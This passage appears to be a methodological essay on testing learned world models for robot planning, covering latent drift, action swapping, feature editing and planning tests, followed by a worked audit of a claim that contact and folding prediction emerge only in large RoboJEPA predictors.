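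D has trained only on real features, so it may also decode predicted ones incorrectly. To check, Cheung and He compared the excess error with latent drift, which doesn't involve the decoder. Across fifteen Push-T checkpoints, the averages of the two measures correlated at 0.85. This makes it less likely that the decoder produced the overall trend, but it doesn't rule out extrapolation, because predictions that drift further from real features might also be harder to decode. For individual predictions on Push-T, the correlation was only 0.012, so drift can't identify which ones have large physical errors.

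### Lower prediction error without better planning

The fifteen checkpoints came from training LeWorldModel further in three runs and saving each run after each of five epochs. The first epoch reduced the prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. After that, the error kept falling, but success stayed about the same. Across the fifteen checkpoints, the correlation between one-step prediction error and planning success was −0.010.

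The planner still had room to improve when the block started in an area that was rare in the training data. Its success rate in those cases began at 80.0%, rose to 89.2% after the first epoch and ended at 87.5%.

However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The first epoch cut the error by 0.00107, and the other four together cut it by only 0.00026. If success had kept rising at the same rate per unit of error removed, it would have gained about one more percentage point. Each checkpoint's success rate comes from 150 attempts, which leaves a chance error of about two points, so the experiment could easily have missed a continuing relationship between error and success.

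TwoRooms provides better evidence. Further training cut its prediction error by 93%, yet planning success changed by −0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +3.1. The baseline succeeded in only 82% to 88% of attempts, so a larger gain was possible. A more accurate next-step prediction, and presumably a more accurate picture of it, therefore doesn't guarantee better planning. Planning also depends on long rollouts and unusual action sequences, which a single-step test on recorded data doesn't cover.

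### Swapping actions

Cheung and He tested whether a predictor uses the action by replacing each action with one from a different moment. The prediction error became 29.1 times as large on Push-T, 15.7 times on TwoRooms and 2.1 times on Cube. The predictions therefore depend on the action in all three tasks.

These ratios are a poor way to compare the tasks because the baseline error on Cube was so large. Multiplying the baseline errors by these factors suggests that the swap increased the error by about 0.09 on Push-T, 0.15 on TwoRooms and 0.27 on Cube. By that measure, the response to the action is strongest on Cube, although it is weakest by ratio.

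Swapping actions can expose a predictor that ignores them, and it takes much less compute than a planning test. It can't show that the predictor responds correctly to small differences between actions, which planning requires when the candidates are similar. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) also recommends an action-sensitivity check before planning. It describes encoders that discard the pusher and the objects because most of the frame never changes. An extra training loss fixed this problem, but with larger encoders it restored the probe scores without restoring planning.

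### Editing features

Another approach is to change a detail in the features and observe what else changes. To do this for colour, Allakhverdov and colleagues encoded 1,024 photos along with copies that had red and blue swapped. From these pairs they calculated a single orthogonal matrix (one that preserves lengths and angles) that converts the original features into those of the recoloured copies. When they applied this matrix to the features of new photos, the decoder drew the photos with red and blue swapped, much as it did for photos recoloured before encoding.

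The decoder had never trained on these edits, so the result is good evidence that the features encode colour in this way. But it doesn't show whether any other network uses the colour. The researchers also warn that the pictures can become implausible if the edited features lie outside the decoder's training data.

To find out whether a model uses its features, one has to edit them inside the model and see how its predictions or actions change. Zhang shifted IRIS's internal features along the directions that his probes had found for the ball and paddle. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and he concludes that the model uses these directions. This doesn't follow, because larger shifts in a random direction would probably also change the predictions more, and he reports no test of random directions. He also measured only how much the predictions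 changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the right way.

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) sets a stricter test. Liu and Chen trained a recurrent model on two colliding discs, edited its 192 internal numbers once to change a disc's velocity, and let it predict the next 12 steps without further input. They compared the result with a simulation in which the disc really had the new velocity. The controls were no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target. Velocity edits restricted to four directions passed the test, so the model's own dynamics carried the change forward. Position edits failed the specificity controls. The model received numerical measurements instead of images and had trained on similar changes in velocity, so the method may work less well on a video model.

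A failed edit doesn't prove that the model ignores a detail, since the edit may have changed too little of the model's representation of it. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that edits to the direction of motion worked only when they changed dozens of independent directions in the model's activations together.

Edits can also damage unrelated information. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a way to limit this in networks that control robots. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, rewrites the internal state h as a longer list f, most of whose entries are zero. The researchers scale a few entries to get f′, convert both lists back, and add only the difference:

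h′ = h + dec(f′) − dec(f)

Whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce therefore stays in h, and the researchers can measure how the edit affects the robot's behaviour.

For a world model, it is useful to decode the edited features and run the planner on them. Suppose an edit is meant to move the block 5 centimetres to the left:

| Decoded picture | Planner's chosen actions | Likely explanation |
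|---|---|---|
| The block moves | They change to suit the new position | The features encode the position and the planner uses it |
| The block moves | They stay the same | The decoder can read the position, but it doesn't affect this plan |
| The block stays | They change to suit the new position | The planner uses something that the decoder doesn't draw |
| The block stays | They stay the same | The edit missed the position, or was too small |

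The second row needs a start and goal for which the new position requires different actions. Random edits of the same size should not produce the result in the first row.

### Planning tests

Letting the robot carry out its plans tests what people ultimately care about, but success doesn't prove that the world model predicts well. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three models on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and measured how well their predicted features matched those of the frames that actually followed. Two of the models, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, could earn high rewards even when this match was poor.

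TD-MPC2 also has networks that estimate rewards and choose actions. When the researchers removed these and planned with the feature predictor alone, versions with accurate predictions did as well as before. Versions trained on images of a pendulum or of the cart and pole had almost no predictive accuracy, and their rewards fell sharply. The removed networks had been compensating for the poor predictions, so a decoded rollout from such a model could be badly wrong even when the robot performs well.

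Probes might not have revealed the problem. In another test, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the true state of the cart and pole as the features and added noise only to the predicted transitions. A probe could still read the state perfectly from real frames, but the reward fell as the noise increased.

Failing a task also doesn't prove that a model's features are inadequate. In Hegde and colleagues' tests, planning by searching directly over actions succeeded only 3% to 8% of the time with every model. But LeWAM's own action-generating network succeeded in 94% of Lift attempts using the same features, so the features were good enough for the task. The researchers attribute the search's failures to its exploiting errors in the predictor.

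Planning results also vary a lot by chance. When Cheung and He evaluated an unchanged Cube model with different random seeds for the planner, its success rate ranged from 58% to 84%. Comparisons therefore need to test each model on the same set of several seeds. They also need a control that receives the same amount of extra training. On TwoRooms, Cheung and He trained a model for five extra epochs with an added loss that taught the encoder the physical state, and the prediction error fell by 92%. Five extra epochs without the added loss reduced it by 93%.

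## A worked audit of a published claim about larger robot world models

Zholus and colleagues trained RoboJEPA's predictor at eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and decoded rollouts from all of them. They conclude from the pictures that contact between the gripper and an object, and structured changes of shape such as folding, "appear only once the predictor is large enough". They write that smaller models blur these interactions away. They call the behaviours effectively emergent with scale, which suggests that small models lack these behaviours and that they first appear at some larger size.

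### What the filmstrips show

The evidence is a set of filmstrips. For each one, every model receives the first frame or frames of an episode that the models hadn't trained on, along with the actions the robot carried out, and predicts what follows. The decoder then turns the predictions into video. The filmstrip has one row for each model size, starting with the smallest at the top, and a bottom row for the real video. Each row shows five evenly spaced moments from the first 20 seconds.

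Three of the eight strips that compare all the model sizes are directly relevant to the claim. Folding appears with larger models in a strip from AgiBot World, which includes recordings of two-armed robots. Contact appears only with larger models in two strips from Bridge, which contains recordings of a small one-armed robot. Zholus and colleagues don't say at which of the eight sizes either behaviour begins.

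All the models use the same encoder and decoder, so a better decoder can't explain a larger model's better pictures. The decoder also trained only on features of real frames, so it couldn't learn to correct any model's mistakes. If a cup rises with the gripper in the 8B row and stays on the table in the 22M row, the predicted features almost certainly differ. The only other possible cause is the decoder's starting noise, because the paper doesn't state whether the rows share it.

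### What the pictures leave open

The strips have no row of re-encoded frames, the control that separates the decoder's errors from the predictor's. The 8B row partly makes up for this because it shows that the decoder can draw contact and folding. But without re-encoded frames, a reader can't tell how close the 8B model's predictions come to the best picture this decoder can produce. Zholus and colleagues also don't report decoding any prediction with several seeds.

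They also don't give a rule for choosing the episodes, and with only three relevant strips the choice could matter a lot. Suppose that size made no difference and each of the eight models independently had a 50% chance of drawing the contact. Of the 256 possible patterns in a strip, seven show contact at every size above some threshold and at none below it. A strip chosen in advance would therefore show a clean threshold 2.7% of the time, but someone who looked through 25 strips would have an even chance of finding at least one. Nothing suggests that the researchers searched this way, and real models don't draw contact at random. Still, a reader needs to know the selection rule to judge how surprising the pattern is.

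The Bridge episodes may also be unusually long for their dataset. The paper lists 25,000 episodes and 48 hours of video for Bridge, or about 7 seconds per episode. A 20-second strip needs an episode almost three times that long, unless the strip is shorter than described.

The resolution mismatch mainly weakens the evidence about folding. The decoder trained only at 240 × 320 pixels, but the folding strip is at 480 × 640. At that resolution the feature grid has 30 × 40 positions instead of 15 × 20, and each vector describes a smaller piece of the scene. The mismatch applies to all eight rows, so it doesn't directly favour the large models, but it could make the decoder more sensitive to errors in the features, which would hurt the small models most. The evidence about contact is less affected because one of the two Bridge strips is at the decoder's training resolution.

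The strips also cover 20 seconds, or about 100 predictions at five a second, while the paper's main error measure averages over nine predictions, or 1.8 seconds. Over such a long rollout, a small model may miss a contact because its predicted arm has drifted. If the predicted gripper closes 3 centimetres to the side of the cup, even a model that handles contact perfectly should leave the cup where it is. The strip would then show an error in tracking the arm rather than in predicting contact.

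Blur in the smaller models' rows is also ambiguous. The predicted features may contain no definite contact, or the decoder may respond badly to features unlike those it trained on. *Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the second problem in image generators. Decoders trained only on features of real images turned the generators' errors into missing texture and unnatural colours. When the researchers fine-tuned a decoder and used it on the same generated features, the FID of the best generator they tested fell from 1.15 to 0.98, so some of the visible faults depended on the decoder.

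A smaller predictor makes larger errors, so this effect could be stronger in its row. But the fine-tuning mainly repaired texture, colour and other local details, so unfamiliar features are a better explanation for a smeared cloth than for a cup that stays on the table while the gripper rises.

### How gradual improvement can look sudden

RoboJEPA's predictor produces one output for each input and is trained to minimise absolute error, which can create an apparent threshold. If a feature has only two possible values, predicting the more likely one minimises the expected error, as it does for a decoder trained on absolute error. A model that assigns a 45% chance to a pick-up will therefore predict a cup on the table, while a slightly better model that assigns 55% will predict a cup in the gripper. Their pictures look very different even though the models are nearly the same.

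Real predictions involve many possible outcomes, and different feature values can switch between them at different points. The prediction may then be a mixture that matches no real frame, which could also explain some of the blur. The length of the predicted vectors wouldn't reveal such mixtures, because RoboJEPA rescales each vector to a standard spread.

### Evidence that doesn't depend on pictures

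Zholus and colleagues found that prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises. They measure compute C in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and fit the lowest error reached at each level of compute with

L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

where E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute. With their fitted values for DROID, the error is roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, 0.26 at 10²¹ and 0.23 at 10²². They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and on DROID it predicted the errors of the 4B and 8B models to within 0.0006 on average. There is no jump, but this doesn't rule one out for contact. The average covers every patch of the image, and the few patches around a gripper barely affect it.

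A simulated pushing task tests contact more directly. The robot has to push a bag of flour 10 to 15 centimetres across a kitchen counter, given an image of the goal. The arm has the same pose in the starting and goal images, so only the bag's position differs. If a model predicted that pushing leaves the bag where it is, the planner would have no reason to move the arm. No model succeeded below about 10²² FLOPs of training, and all of them began to succeed above that level.

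This is good evidence that the predicted features of the successful models respond to contact in a useful way, but weaker evidence that the predictor changed suddenly. The bag takes up a small part of the image, and the planner can use the bag's predicted movement only if that movement changes the distance to the goal by more than the prediction errors do. Success could therefore appear abruptly even if the predictions improved steadily. The standard for success was also low, since the bag only had to move towards its target.

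The pushing results can't show whether a small model would also succeed with enough training, although Zholus and colleagues write that the ability appears at this level of compute "regardless of the model size". The models that passed that level had 2, 4 or 8 billion parameters, and all the smaller models trained with less compute. An 8B model reaches 10²² FLOPs after about 16,000 ordinary training steps plus the 5,000-step final phase that the paper describes. A 300M model would need about 625,000 ordinary steps to use as much.

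Other tasks suggest that smaller models can handle some kinds of contact. In one, the simulated arm already holds a banana, can or mug and must carry it to a new position without opening the gripper. A basic ability to do this appeared at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which the researchers associate with models of 50 to 100 million parameters. The task may require less understanding of contact than pushing does, because a model could often succeed by keeping the gripper closed and matching the arm's position in the goal image.

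On a real robot arm, the success rates were:

| Predictor | Grasp | Object Lift | Pick and Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22M | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50M | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100M | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300M | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1B | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2B | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4B | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8B | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improve with model size, but even the smaller models sometimes kept hold of the object. Zholus and colleagues write that only models with at least 2 billion parameters keep the gripper closed after grasping. Yet the 100M and 1B models succeeded in 20% and 24% of attempts at Object Lift, which requires the robot to be holding the object in the air at the end.

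The difference between the two largest models is less certain. With the 30 attempts per task that the paper reports, each rate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The rise in grasping from 30% to 67% is unlikely to be chance, but the step from 60% to 67% could be. On Pick and Place, the 2B model did best, and the 8B model scored lower than the 4B model on a partial-credit measure (42% against 49%). The largest gap between the 4B and 8B models is 20 points, on Object Lift, but the rates there include 2% and 8%, which are possible with 50 attempts and not with 30. The gap is about twice its standard error with 50 attempts, but only 1.6 times with 30.

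These robot results also concern short predictions. The planner plans five steps ahead, or about one second, and gets new camera images after every two actions. The results therefore can't confirm that a model predicts contact correctly 10 or 20 seconds into a rollout.

The training method matters too. When the researchers trained the RoboJEPA models to predict only two steps from their own output, a 300M model did better than a 1B model at reaching around an obstacle. When they extended this training to ten steps and added higher-resolution images, success followed compute much more closely. *LeWAM*, which trains one model end to end to predict both features and actions, reports success in 89.7% of contact-rich planning tasks, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPAs. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, but both suggest that a larger predictor isn't the only way to get better contact.

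### Which version of the claim holds up

The evidence supports the narrower claim that, among the RoboJEPA models tested, those with at least 2 billion parameters and about 10²² FLOPs of training predicted the effects of pushing well enough for planning, while the smaller models with less training did not. The Bridge strips are consistent with this. It is also reasonable to say that larger RoboJEPA models are better at grasping and lifting.

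The evidence doesn't establish a minimum model size for predicting contact, because size and compute rose together. The word "only" is too strong for contact in general, because small models sometimes predict grasping, lifting and carrying. The claim that contact prediction is emergent remains unproven, since both the pictures and the pushing task could make gradual progress look like a threshold.

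The claim about folding has much less support. It rests on one strip at a resolution the decoder wasn't trained on, and no other test in the paper involves folding. The 8B model plausibly predicts folding better than the 22M model, but one strip isn't enough to establish that.

### Further tests, from cheapest to most expensive

1. **Publish the missing details.** Zholus and colleagues could state how they chose the episodes, which checkpoints they used and whether the rows share their starting noise. This requires no computing.

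2. **Add re-encoded frames.** Each existing strip needs one more row, and the folding episode needs a second strip at 240 × 320. If the fold is missing from the re-encoded row, its appearance in the 8B row is suspect.

3. **Decode with more seeds and steps.** Twenty shared seeds per row, at 2, 10 and 50 denoising steps, would show whether the contact depends on the decoder's noise. If the cup rises with the gripper in 20 out of 20 pictures for one model and 11 out of 20 for another, the features of the second don't settle the matter.

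4. **Measure latent drift around the object.** This means comparing predicted and real features only in the patches near the gripper and object, at every step and for every size. A useful baseline is to repeat the features of the starting frame. A model that can't beat this baseline once the object moves hasn't predicted the movement. This test doesn't use the decoder, so it can help to explain the blur.

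5. **Replay the actions with the gripper open.** A model that predicts contact should now leave the cup behind. If the cup still rises with the arm, the model may only have learned that objects near a rising gripper usually rise too.

6. **Add the small model's error gradually.** *RAC* (2026) compares image decoders by adding known amounts of random noise to their features. A decoder that worked in four steps changed its pictures 45% to 80% less than a one-step decoder, so the same size of error can look very different through different decoders. Random noise is a poor substitute for a predictor's errors, however, since Lei and colleagues found that generated features don't differ from real ones in this way. It would be better to decode z + t(ẑ − z), where z is the real feature, ẑ the small model's prediction and t rises from 0 to 1. If the contact disappears at t = 0.1, even a small error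 can hide it. If it survives until t = 0.8, the small model's features are a long way from showing contact.

7. **Test many episodes chosen by a fixed rule.** People who don't know the model size could mark whether contact occurs in each decoded video and whether it matches the real one. Running the models is cheap. On one graphics card, the 1B model takes about 45 milliseconds to advance 16 single-view rollouts by one step, so 1,000 rollouts of 20 seconds would take about five minutes, plus encoding and decoding. Most of the cost would be the labelling.

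8. **Fine-tune a second decoder on noisy features.** *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) recommends this to stop decoders from overreacting to imperfect features. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), training with noise cut the FID of generated images from 16.14 to 8.38 for one encoder, while reconstructions of real images became slightly worse. If contact appears in the small models' rows with the new decoder, the original decoder was hiding it.

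9. **Compare sizes at equal compute.** Existing checkpoints allow this wherever the models' training compute overlaps. To separate size from compute at the pushing threshold, someone would have to train a 300M model to 10²² FLOPs. If it pushed the bag as well as the 2B model does, compute would explain the result better than size. If it failed, a minimum size would become much more plausible.
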